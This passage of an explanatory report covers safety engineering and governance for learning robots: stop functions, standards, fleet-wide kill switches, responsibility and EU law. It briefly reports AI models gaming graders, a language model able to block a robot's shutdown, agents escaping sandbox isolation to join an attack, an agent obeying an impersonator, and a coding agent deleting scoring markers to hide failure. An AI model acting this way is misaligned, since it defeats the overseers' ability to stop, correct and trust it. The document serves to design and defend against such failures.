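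Moving a skill out of simulation is harder. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest rehearsing this step with two simulators, where the robot learns in the less accurate one and the designer then tests it in the more accurate one. A skill that fails in the second simulator is unlikely to work in a real warehouse. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because both simulators may leave out the same thing, such as children.

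Designers can also restrict which goals the system may propose. A patrol robot might be free to invent goals of the form "reach this place faster" or "recognise this kind of leak", and would have to ask before trying anything else. A person can read a goal written as a sentence far more easily than billions of parameters. But a robot could pursue a harmless goal in a harmful way, such as blocking an entrance to keep an aisle clear. Its actions therefore need limits too, and somebody has to revise both sets of limits as its abilities grow.

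Ecoffet and colleagues would like the search never to try a catastrophic behaviour, even once. As a simple test, they propose finding as many new ways of moving as possible without ever trying one that hits a wall. The search would have to predict collisions from similar behaviours it has already tried, and such predictions are least reliable for the most novel behaviours.

Human judgement at every step would be safer but doesn't scale. If a search produces 10,000 variants a night and each takes a minute to watch, a person would need about 167 hours to review one night's output. A model trained on human preferences could evaluate most of the variants instead. But that model would be another grader, and a system that learned to score well with it would pass even if people would have rejected the system.

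Staged release looks like the most practical of these safeguards. The search runs in the laboratory, and an engineer picks out one useful skill. The manufacturer then freezes that skill, writes a specification for it and tests it like any other product before sending it to a few robots. This gives the robot a definite task that it can fail, which open-ended learning does not. The drawback is that the robot no longer invents skills on site, which matters in a flooded mine but hardly at all in a warehouse.

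Freezing a skill doesn't remove a habit of pleasing the grader, and a robot with that habit would do well in these tests. For a language-model robot, the manufacturer could use Højmark and colleagues' method to train two copies with opposite beliefs about what the inspector rewards. If only one copy slows down for people, the robot was slowing down to please the inspector.

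## Stop functions, approval of changes and responsibility

Even a frozen, well-tested skill will sometimes fail in a warehouse. Somebody then has to stop the robot, approve the repair and take responsibility for any harm. Engineers have used standard stop functions for decades, but they designed most of these functions for machines that stay in one place or at least stay upright.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

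A person triggers an emergency stop by hand. The international standard ISO 13850, which Perez discusses in *The Law of Stop*, requires that a single human action start the stop and that the stop override all other functions. A patrol robot usually has a red button that stays down when pressed. Releasing the button doesn't restart the robot. Restarting takes a separate command. The robot's own safety devices trigger a protective stop. For example, a laser scanner near the floor halts the motors when it detects a leg within a set distance. Many robots resume by themselves once the leg is gone.

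Neither kind of stop should depend on the software that chooses the robot's actions. In a common design, two separate circuits run through the button and carry current during normal operation. Pressing the button breaks both. A safety relay then disconnects the motors, whatever the software commands, and springs close the brakes, which need power to stay open. A broken wire has the same effect. Palisade's robot dog lacked this kind of circuit. Its red button only triggered a software shutdown, which the language model could prevent.

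A robot that stops this way still travels some distance. If it moves at speed $v$, takes time $t$ to react and slows down at rate $a$, it covers

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

The patrol robot needs 1.05 metres to stop from 1.5 metres a second, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking of 1.5 metres per second squared. At 0.5 metres a second, it needs about 0.18 metres. The scanner has to detect people from further away than the stopping distance, which increases if a heavy load weakens the braking.

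The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 lists three ways to stop a machine. A category 0 stop removes power at once. A category 1 stop brakes the machine in a controlled way and then removes power, while a category 2 stop brakes it in the same way but leaves the power on so it can hold its position. An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1.

A Category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, suits a wheeled robot on a flat floor but is dangerous for a legged one. If a 70-kilogram humanoid loses power while standing and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, roughly ten times the kinetic energy of a 50-kilogram robot rolling at 1.5 metres a second. A designer could instead have the humanoid kneel and set a hardware timer to cut the power after two seconds, whether or not it has finished kneeling. For those two seconds, the stop depends on the software that keeps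 the robot balanced, which should be small and separate from any learned policy or language model that decides where the robot goes.

Stopping in the wrong place can also be dangerous. A driverless car that halts on a railway crossing isn't in a safe state, meaning one it can remain in without endangering anyone. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. Perez counts this as one of only two cases of resistance to a stop among 1,213 recorded incidents of harm from AI. Cruise said at the time that the car had moved to a safer place to pull over. If so, it did roughly what a good stop function should do, although the officer couldn't have known that.

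People also have to use the button. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding people about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped someone else that July, it was stopped within about two minutes. Two cases can't prove that the campaign worked, but it would cost warehouse owners little to have every cleaner practise stopping the patrol robot.

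### Which standards cover which robots

According to the engineering association IEEE (2025), most robot standards assume that a machine is fixed or stable without power. BSI, the British standards body, likewise reports that existing standards either exclude industrial balancing robots or cover them only in part.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | Risks from moving around |
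| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Balancing robots |
| ISO 13482 | Robots outside industry, such as household robots | Industrial sites |
| Working draft for industrial mobile robots | Mobile robots in workplaces that restrict public access | Industrial trucks and balancing robots |
| ISO/CD 25785-1 (draft) | Balancing robots, with legs or wheels, in the same kind of workplace | Homes, public places and robots that an operator steers |

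The draft in the last row, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, matters most for humanoids. It was still at the committee stage in June 2026. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, reports in *how global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. The standard would cover a humanoid that patrols a closed warehouse but not the same humanoid in a shopping centre, where a fall would endanger far more people.

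Research is similarly uneven. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety, while fewer covered cybersecurity, standards or social effects. China is trying to address several of these gaps at once with a draft guideline that calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including ones for safety governance and for grading what the robots can do (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

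### Control outside the agent

A good stop button may not be enough for a robot that runs on a language model, because the model, its tools and the robot's body may be in different places. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez argues that lawmakers focus too much on the button. A rule on stopping must also settle who may stop the system, what evidence justifies stopping it and whose knowledge counts.

The technical argument starts from the fact that a model only produces output, which a separate program turns into action. That program is ordinary software, so people can block it by cancelling a password or cutting a connection. If nobody can guarantee from inside the model that it will accept a stop, the law should require permissions that limit in advance what the system can do, and outside controls that work even if the model doesn't comply. An instruction to allow shutdown doesn't meet this requirement,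 because the model weighs it along with everything else.

For the patrol robot, the building could open only the doors on tonight's route, a separate limiter could cap the robot's speed, and the guard could cut power to the charger. These controls could all operate independently of the robot's software, but any one alone would leave gaps. Perez lists six places to interrupt an AI agent, from the model to the power supply, and stopping the system at one may leave it active at another. If the model's owner blocks its responses, an arm may still finish a movement from an earlier command.

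Outside layers can fail too. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware designed to reprogram the plant's safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from that incident that the company shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone.

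An agent can also stop for the wrong person. Perez describes one that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave administrator rights to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's. Remote commands therefore need authentication, but a stop button on the robot's body should work for anyone, including a cleaner without an account who sees the robot crushing somebody's foot. A burglar could press the button too, so the robot should send an alarm when it stops and restart only for someone with authority. Stopping one patrol robot needlessly usually does little harm, but restarting it too soon could hurt someone.

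Perez had two language models classify the 1,213 incidents and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. This is partly because the database collects harms that occurred and tends to miss those that someone prevented. In most of the cases where a stop was possible but absent, people had the technical means to stop the system but lacked the legal authority. Where the harm was physical, however, the technical means were missing in 51 of 64 such cases. Only nine of those 51 involved robots, so the figures are weak evidence about robots in particular, but they do weaken Perez's broader claim that stopping is not fundamentally an engineering problem. A law that lets an inspector order a robot to stop is of little use if the robot has no working stop function.

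### Stopping a whole fleet

OpenAI introduced a central stop for its research systems in November 2026. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a service that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each research job gets an identification number. Whenever the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop the job, Control Room denies it permission. The delay arises because the system briefly stores recent permissions to avoid looking each one up again.

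This is close to what Perez recommends, because the check doesn't depend on the job's own code. If Control Room itself fails, it refuses all requests. At launch this applied only to research on the most advanced models, and the rest was due to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when the stop order arrives, and the underlying process may keep running without the model. Someone has to notice the problem first. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. Suppose, as in the earlier example of fleet learning, that a faulty update causes 80 collisions in an eight-hour working day, or one every six minutes. About five more collisions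 would happen during a 30-minute review, and an average of about 0.1 during the 35-second delay. A fleet owner would therefore prevent more collisions by speeding up the decision than by speeding up the switch.

At 1.5 metres a second, a patrol robot covers 52 metres in 35 seconds, so the central system is too slow to prevent collisions. The scanner and the red button still have to do that, while the central system deals with bad updates and stolen keys.

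A stop message wouldn't reach robots that were out of contact. If 0.5 per cent of a 10,000-robot fleet were offline, 50 robots would carry on. The owner could instead give each robot a permission to operate that expires unless the control centre renews it. A separate safety controller on the robot would check the permission and bring the robot to a safe state when it expired. This also helps with the lost stop receivers described in the discussion of selection, because a robot that couldn't receive renewals would stop by itself. Losing its receiver would no longer benefit a robot unless it also lost the safety controller.

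A short permission stops robots quickly but also halts them whenever the wireless signal drops. Suppose each robot loses contact for more than two seconds 20 times a day, but for more than 35 seconds only once. A two-second permission would cause 200,000 needless halts a day across the fleet, and a 35-second one would cause 10,000. As a compromise, the robot could slow to 0.5 metres a second after two seconds without contact and stop after 35, travelling about 20 metres at most.

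If Control Room refuses every request during a fault, OpenAI loses research time. If a fleet system did the same, hundreds of robots might stop in hospital corridors at the same time and keep beds from getting through. Each robot would need local software that could move it aside before it stopped. The control centre would also need a complete list of robots, confirmation that each had stopped, and a way to find robots running unregistered software. The Insider reports that OpenAI likewise keeps checking for models running outside its system.

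In a September 2025 speech, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, argued that kill switches must be built into the hardware, because safety software relies on the hardware underneath working correctly (TechRadar, *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*). This is easier in robots, because a simple circuit can disconnect a robot's battery and motors.

### The responsibility gap

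Stopping a robot limits the harm but doesn't determine who is responsible for it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some learning machines do. Traditionally, the manufacturer is responsible if a machine fails in normal use, and the operator is responsible for using it wrongly. This is fair because each could have known and controlled what the machine would do. But a machine that changes its own behaviour by learning may do things that neither could predict. Matthias thought it would then be unjust to blame either of them, so society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

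Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that there is a responsibility gap. The fact that nobody could predict a particular act doesn't seem enough to show that nobody is responsible for it. A person who lets an untrained dog loose in a playground can't predict which child it will bite, but has chosen to take the risk. The owner of a patrol robot that retrains itself every night has made a similar choice. If the manufacturer estimates from tests that the robot will have one collision in 10,000 hours, it knows enough to be responsible for collisions even though it can't predict where they will happen.

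This reply is weaker when everyone took reasonable care and the robot did something of a kind nobody had imagined. A court can still make the manufacturer pay, as it can for other defective products, but that doesn't decide who is to blame. Perhaps nobody is, as when a properly maintained brake fails. Matthias's responsibility gap is probably real but limited to a small share of the unexpected things learning machines do.

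A company can also shift blame onto a person who had little control. Perez cites the term "liability sponge" for a human supervisor who takes the blame for an automated system. A remote worker who watches a dozen delivery robots and has two seconds to react would clearly be at risk of becoming one.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for the kind of control that would prevent such gaps. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that people can trace the system's actions to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible.

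Neither condition requires anyone to steer the robot. A guard who presses "approve" every few seconds without understanding the robot is constantly involved but still fails the tracing condition. Eiben and colleagues rely on the idea that control can be indirect when they propose that robots reproduce only in supervised centres.

The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count. The owner wants fast rounds, the cleaner wants space, and the guard wants the robot out of the way. A robot could track the owner's reasons perfectly and still treat the cleaner badly. Tracing has a different weakness, since a company can appoint a "responsible person" who does not really understand the robot. But nobody would qualify if understanding meant knowing why billions of parameters produced a certain turn. A workable standard is probably that the person knows what the robot can do, how often it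 fails and how to stop it.

A system can also meet both conditions and still be hard to stop. Suppose a designer makes a patrol robot ignore stop commands from people it doesn't recognise, for good security reasons. The robot's behaviour follows those reasons, and an informed designer answers for it, but a visitor whose coat has caught in the wheels can't stop the robot. A system therefore needs a working stop function as well as meeting the two conditions.

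Danger avoidance can satisfy both conditions. When the patrol robot turns back from smoke, it responds to a fact that matters to its owner, and its behaviour can be traced to the engineer who set the penalty for damage. Tracking fails if an accidental penalty for losing power makes the robot avoid the guard, because the robot is then responding to a penalty that no longer reflects anyone's reasons. Tracing can still succeed, because others can identify the mistake made by the engineer who counted an authorised shutdown as a power failure.

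Exact copies from a central factory meet the tracking and tracing conditions at least as well as the original, provided that whoever approved the design also decided how many to build. Variation weakens tracking because selection rewards results however the robots achieve them, and it weakens tracing because the head of the reproduction centre may not understand the robots the centre makes. Screening each new robot at least gives the head a specific decision to be responsible for.

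Learning can improve tracking (how well the robot responds to human reasons) but weaken tracing (whether someone understands the robot well enough to answer for what it does). A guard who shows the robot a quieter route helps it act on the reasons of the people on site. But if the robot retrains itself on that correction overnight, nobody knows enough about its new policy the next morning to answer for it. With batch learning, the engineer who approves each version knows enough to answer for it.

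### What the law requires of machines that change

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, is the closest thing to a law on learning robots. It prohibits control systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" from making a machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it requires that people can correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. Manufacturers must include in their risk assessment how they intend the behaviour to evolve. Autonomous mobile machines also need a supervisory function that lets a person stop them remotely or send them to a safe position.

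The strictest procedure, assessment by an independent body, applies when machine learning with self-evolving behaviour performs a safety function. A patrol robot probably needs this assessment if it learns to recognise people and relies on that to stop in time, but probably not if a fixed laser scanner stops it and learning affects only its route. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learning out of the stop function, which is good engineering anyway. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a policy that the manufacturer froze after training still counts as self-evolving.

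The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which under the 2024 text include AI safety components in products that need independent assessment. Providers must let a human overseer halt the system in a safe state. If the system keeps learning, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort later inputs. For example, a patrol robot might avoid an aisle because people often stop it there, and then collect no data that could correct this behaviour.

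The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes that the provider specified in advance and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. A warehouse owner who substantially modifies a high-risk robot becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. Perez warns that the duty to act can then fall on the party less able to stop the system. The original manufacturer must still cooperate, but mainly to help with the assessment. Perez also notes that the Act gives no public authority the power to use the stop function directly and doesn't define a safe state.

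The Act's timetable has been less stable than its content. Under the 2024 text, the high-risk rules were to apply to most listed uses from August 2026 and to AI in products such as machinery from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates until December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so manufacturers can't plan from the 2024 text alone.

In the United States, the clearest rules on changing products apply to medical devices. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the "predetermined change control plan", in which a manufacturer states in advance what may change, how, and what evidence it will need before each update. The regulator approves the plan once, and updates that stay within it need no new approval. The patrol robot's steering correction would fit such a plan well, because the designer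 sets its limits and tests them before release. Retraining the whole policy would be much harder to describe in advance.

Lee and colleagues contrast American flexibility with European caution, and point out that the American plans offer less structure for unplanned changes, such as those that arise when a robot's surroundings change. But the AI Act also accepts changes that the provider specified in advance, so the two approaches differ less than this contrast suggests. The difference is larger outside medicine. A warehouse robot needs no comparable federal approval in the United States, and Perez finds no American law specific to AI that gives anyone the power to halt a running system.

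Europe's revised Product Liability Directive also extends liability to software, including failures that result from updates, for products sold from December 2026. Lee and colleagues note that poor documentation increases a manufacturer's exposure to liability when a court can't establish how a failure occurred. A company that keeps no records while its robots learn therefore takes a legal risk as well as a technical one.

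### Data recorders

After an accident, investigators need to know what the robot sensed, which version of its policy was running, what action the policy selected, and what the motors did. They also need the time and source of every stop command. Without a record of these commands, they couldn't tell whether the robot received a stop command but didn't stop, or never received one. In 2017, the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on aircraft flight recorders.

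The EU's Machinery Regulation requires software-based safety systems to allow data on their safety decisions to be recorded, and that data must remain available for a year. Records of safety-software versions must be kept for five years after each upload. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and providers must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months.

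Basic readings take little storage. Recording two hundred four-byte measurements ten times a second produces about 690 megabytes a day, or 250 gigabytes a year. Video at four megabits a second takes about 43 gigabytes a day, so the recorder might keep only the footage from the minutes around each stop or collision.

Continual learning makes recording harder, because investigators also need the exact policy that was running at the time. Saving a 6.6-gigabyte model every night would take about 2.4 terabytes a year for each robot. A robot that learned after every trip would need far more storage. If versions are frozen, the manufacturer can keep one copy of each for the whole fleet, and the recorder only has to store the fingerprint of the version in use. Investigators can then rerun that version on the recorded sensor data and test whether a change, such as better lighting, would have altered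 the decision.

The recorder should have its own small battery, since an emergency stop may cut the main supply just when the data matters most. The robot's software should be able to add entries but not change or delete them. Otherwise, a language-model agent could hide a failure by rewriting its logs, as the coding agent hid one by removing the markers that its scoring software checked for.

Investigators also have to match each record to the right robot. In December 2026, China proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids that would give each robot a unique, tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The standard would also define the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers, operators and recyclers. To protect privacy, it would require that data be deleted within set time limits and that everything on a robot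 be irreversibly erased when it is scrapped. An owner could then destroy the evidence of an accident by scrapping the robot that caused it, unless the owner first had to hand over a copy of the safety records.
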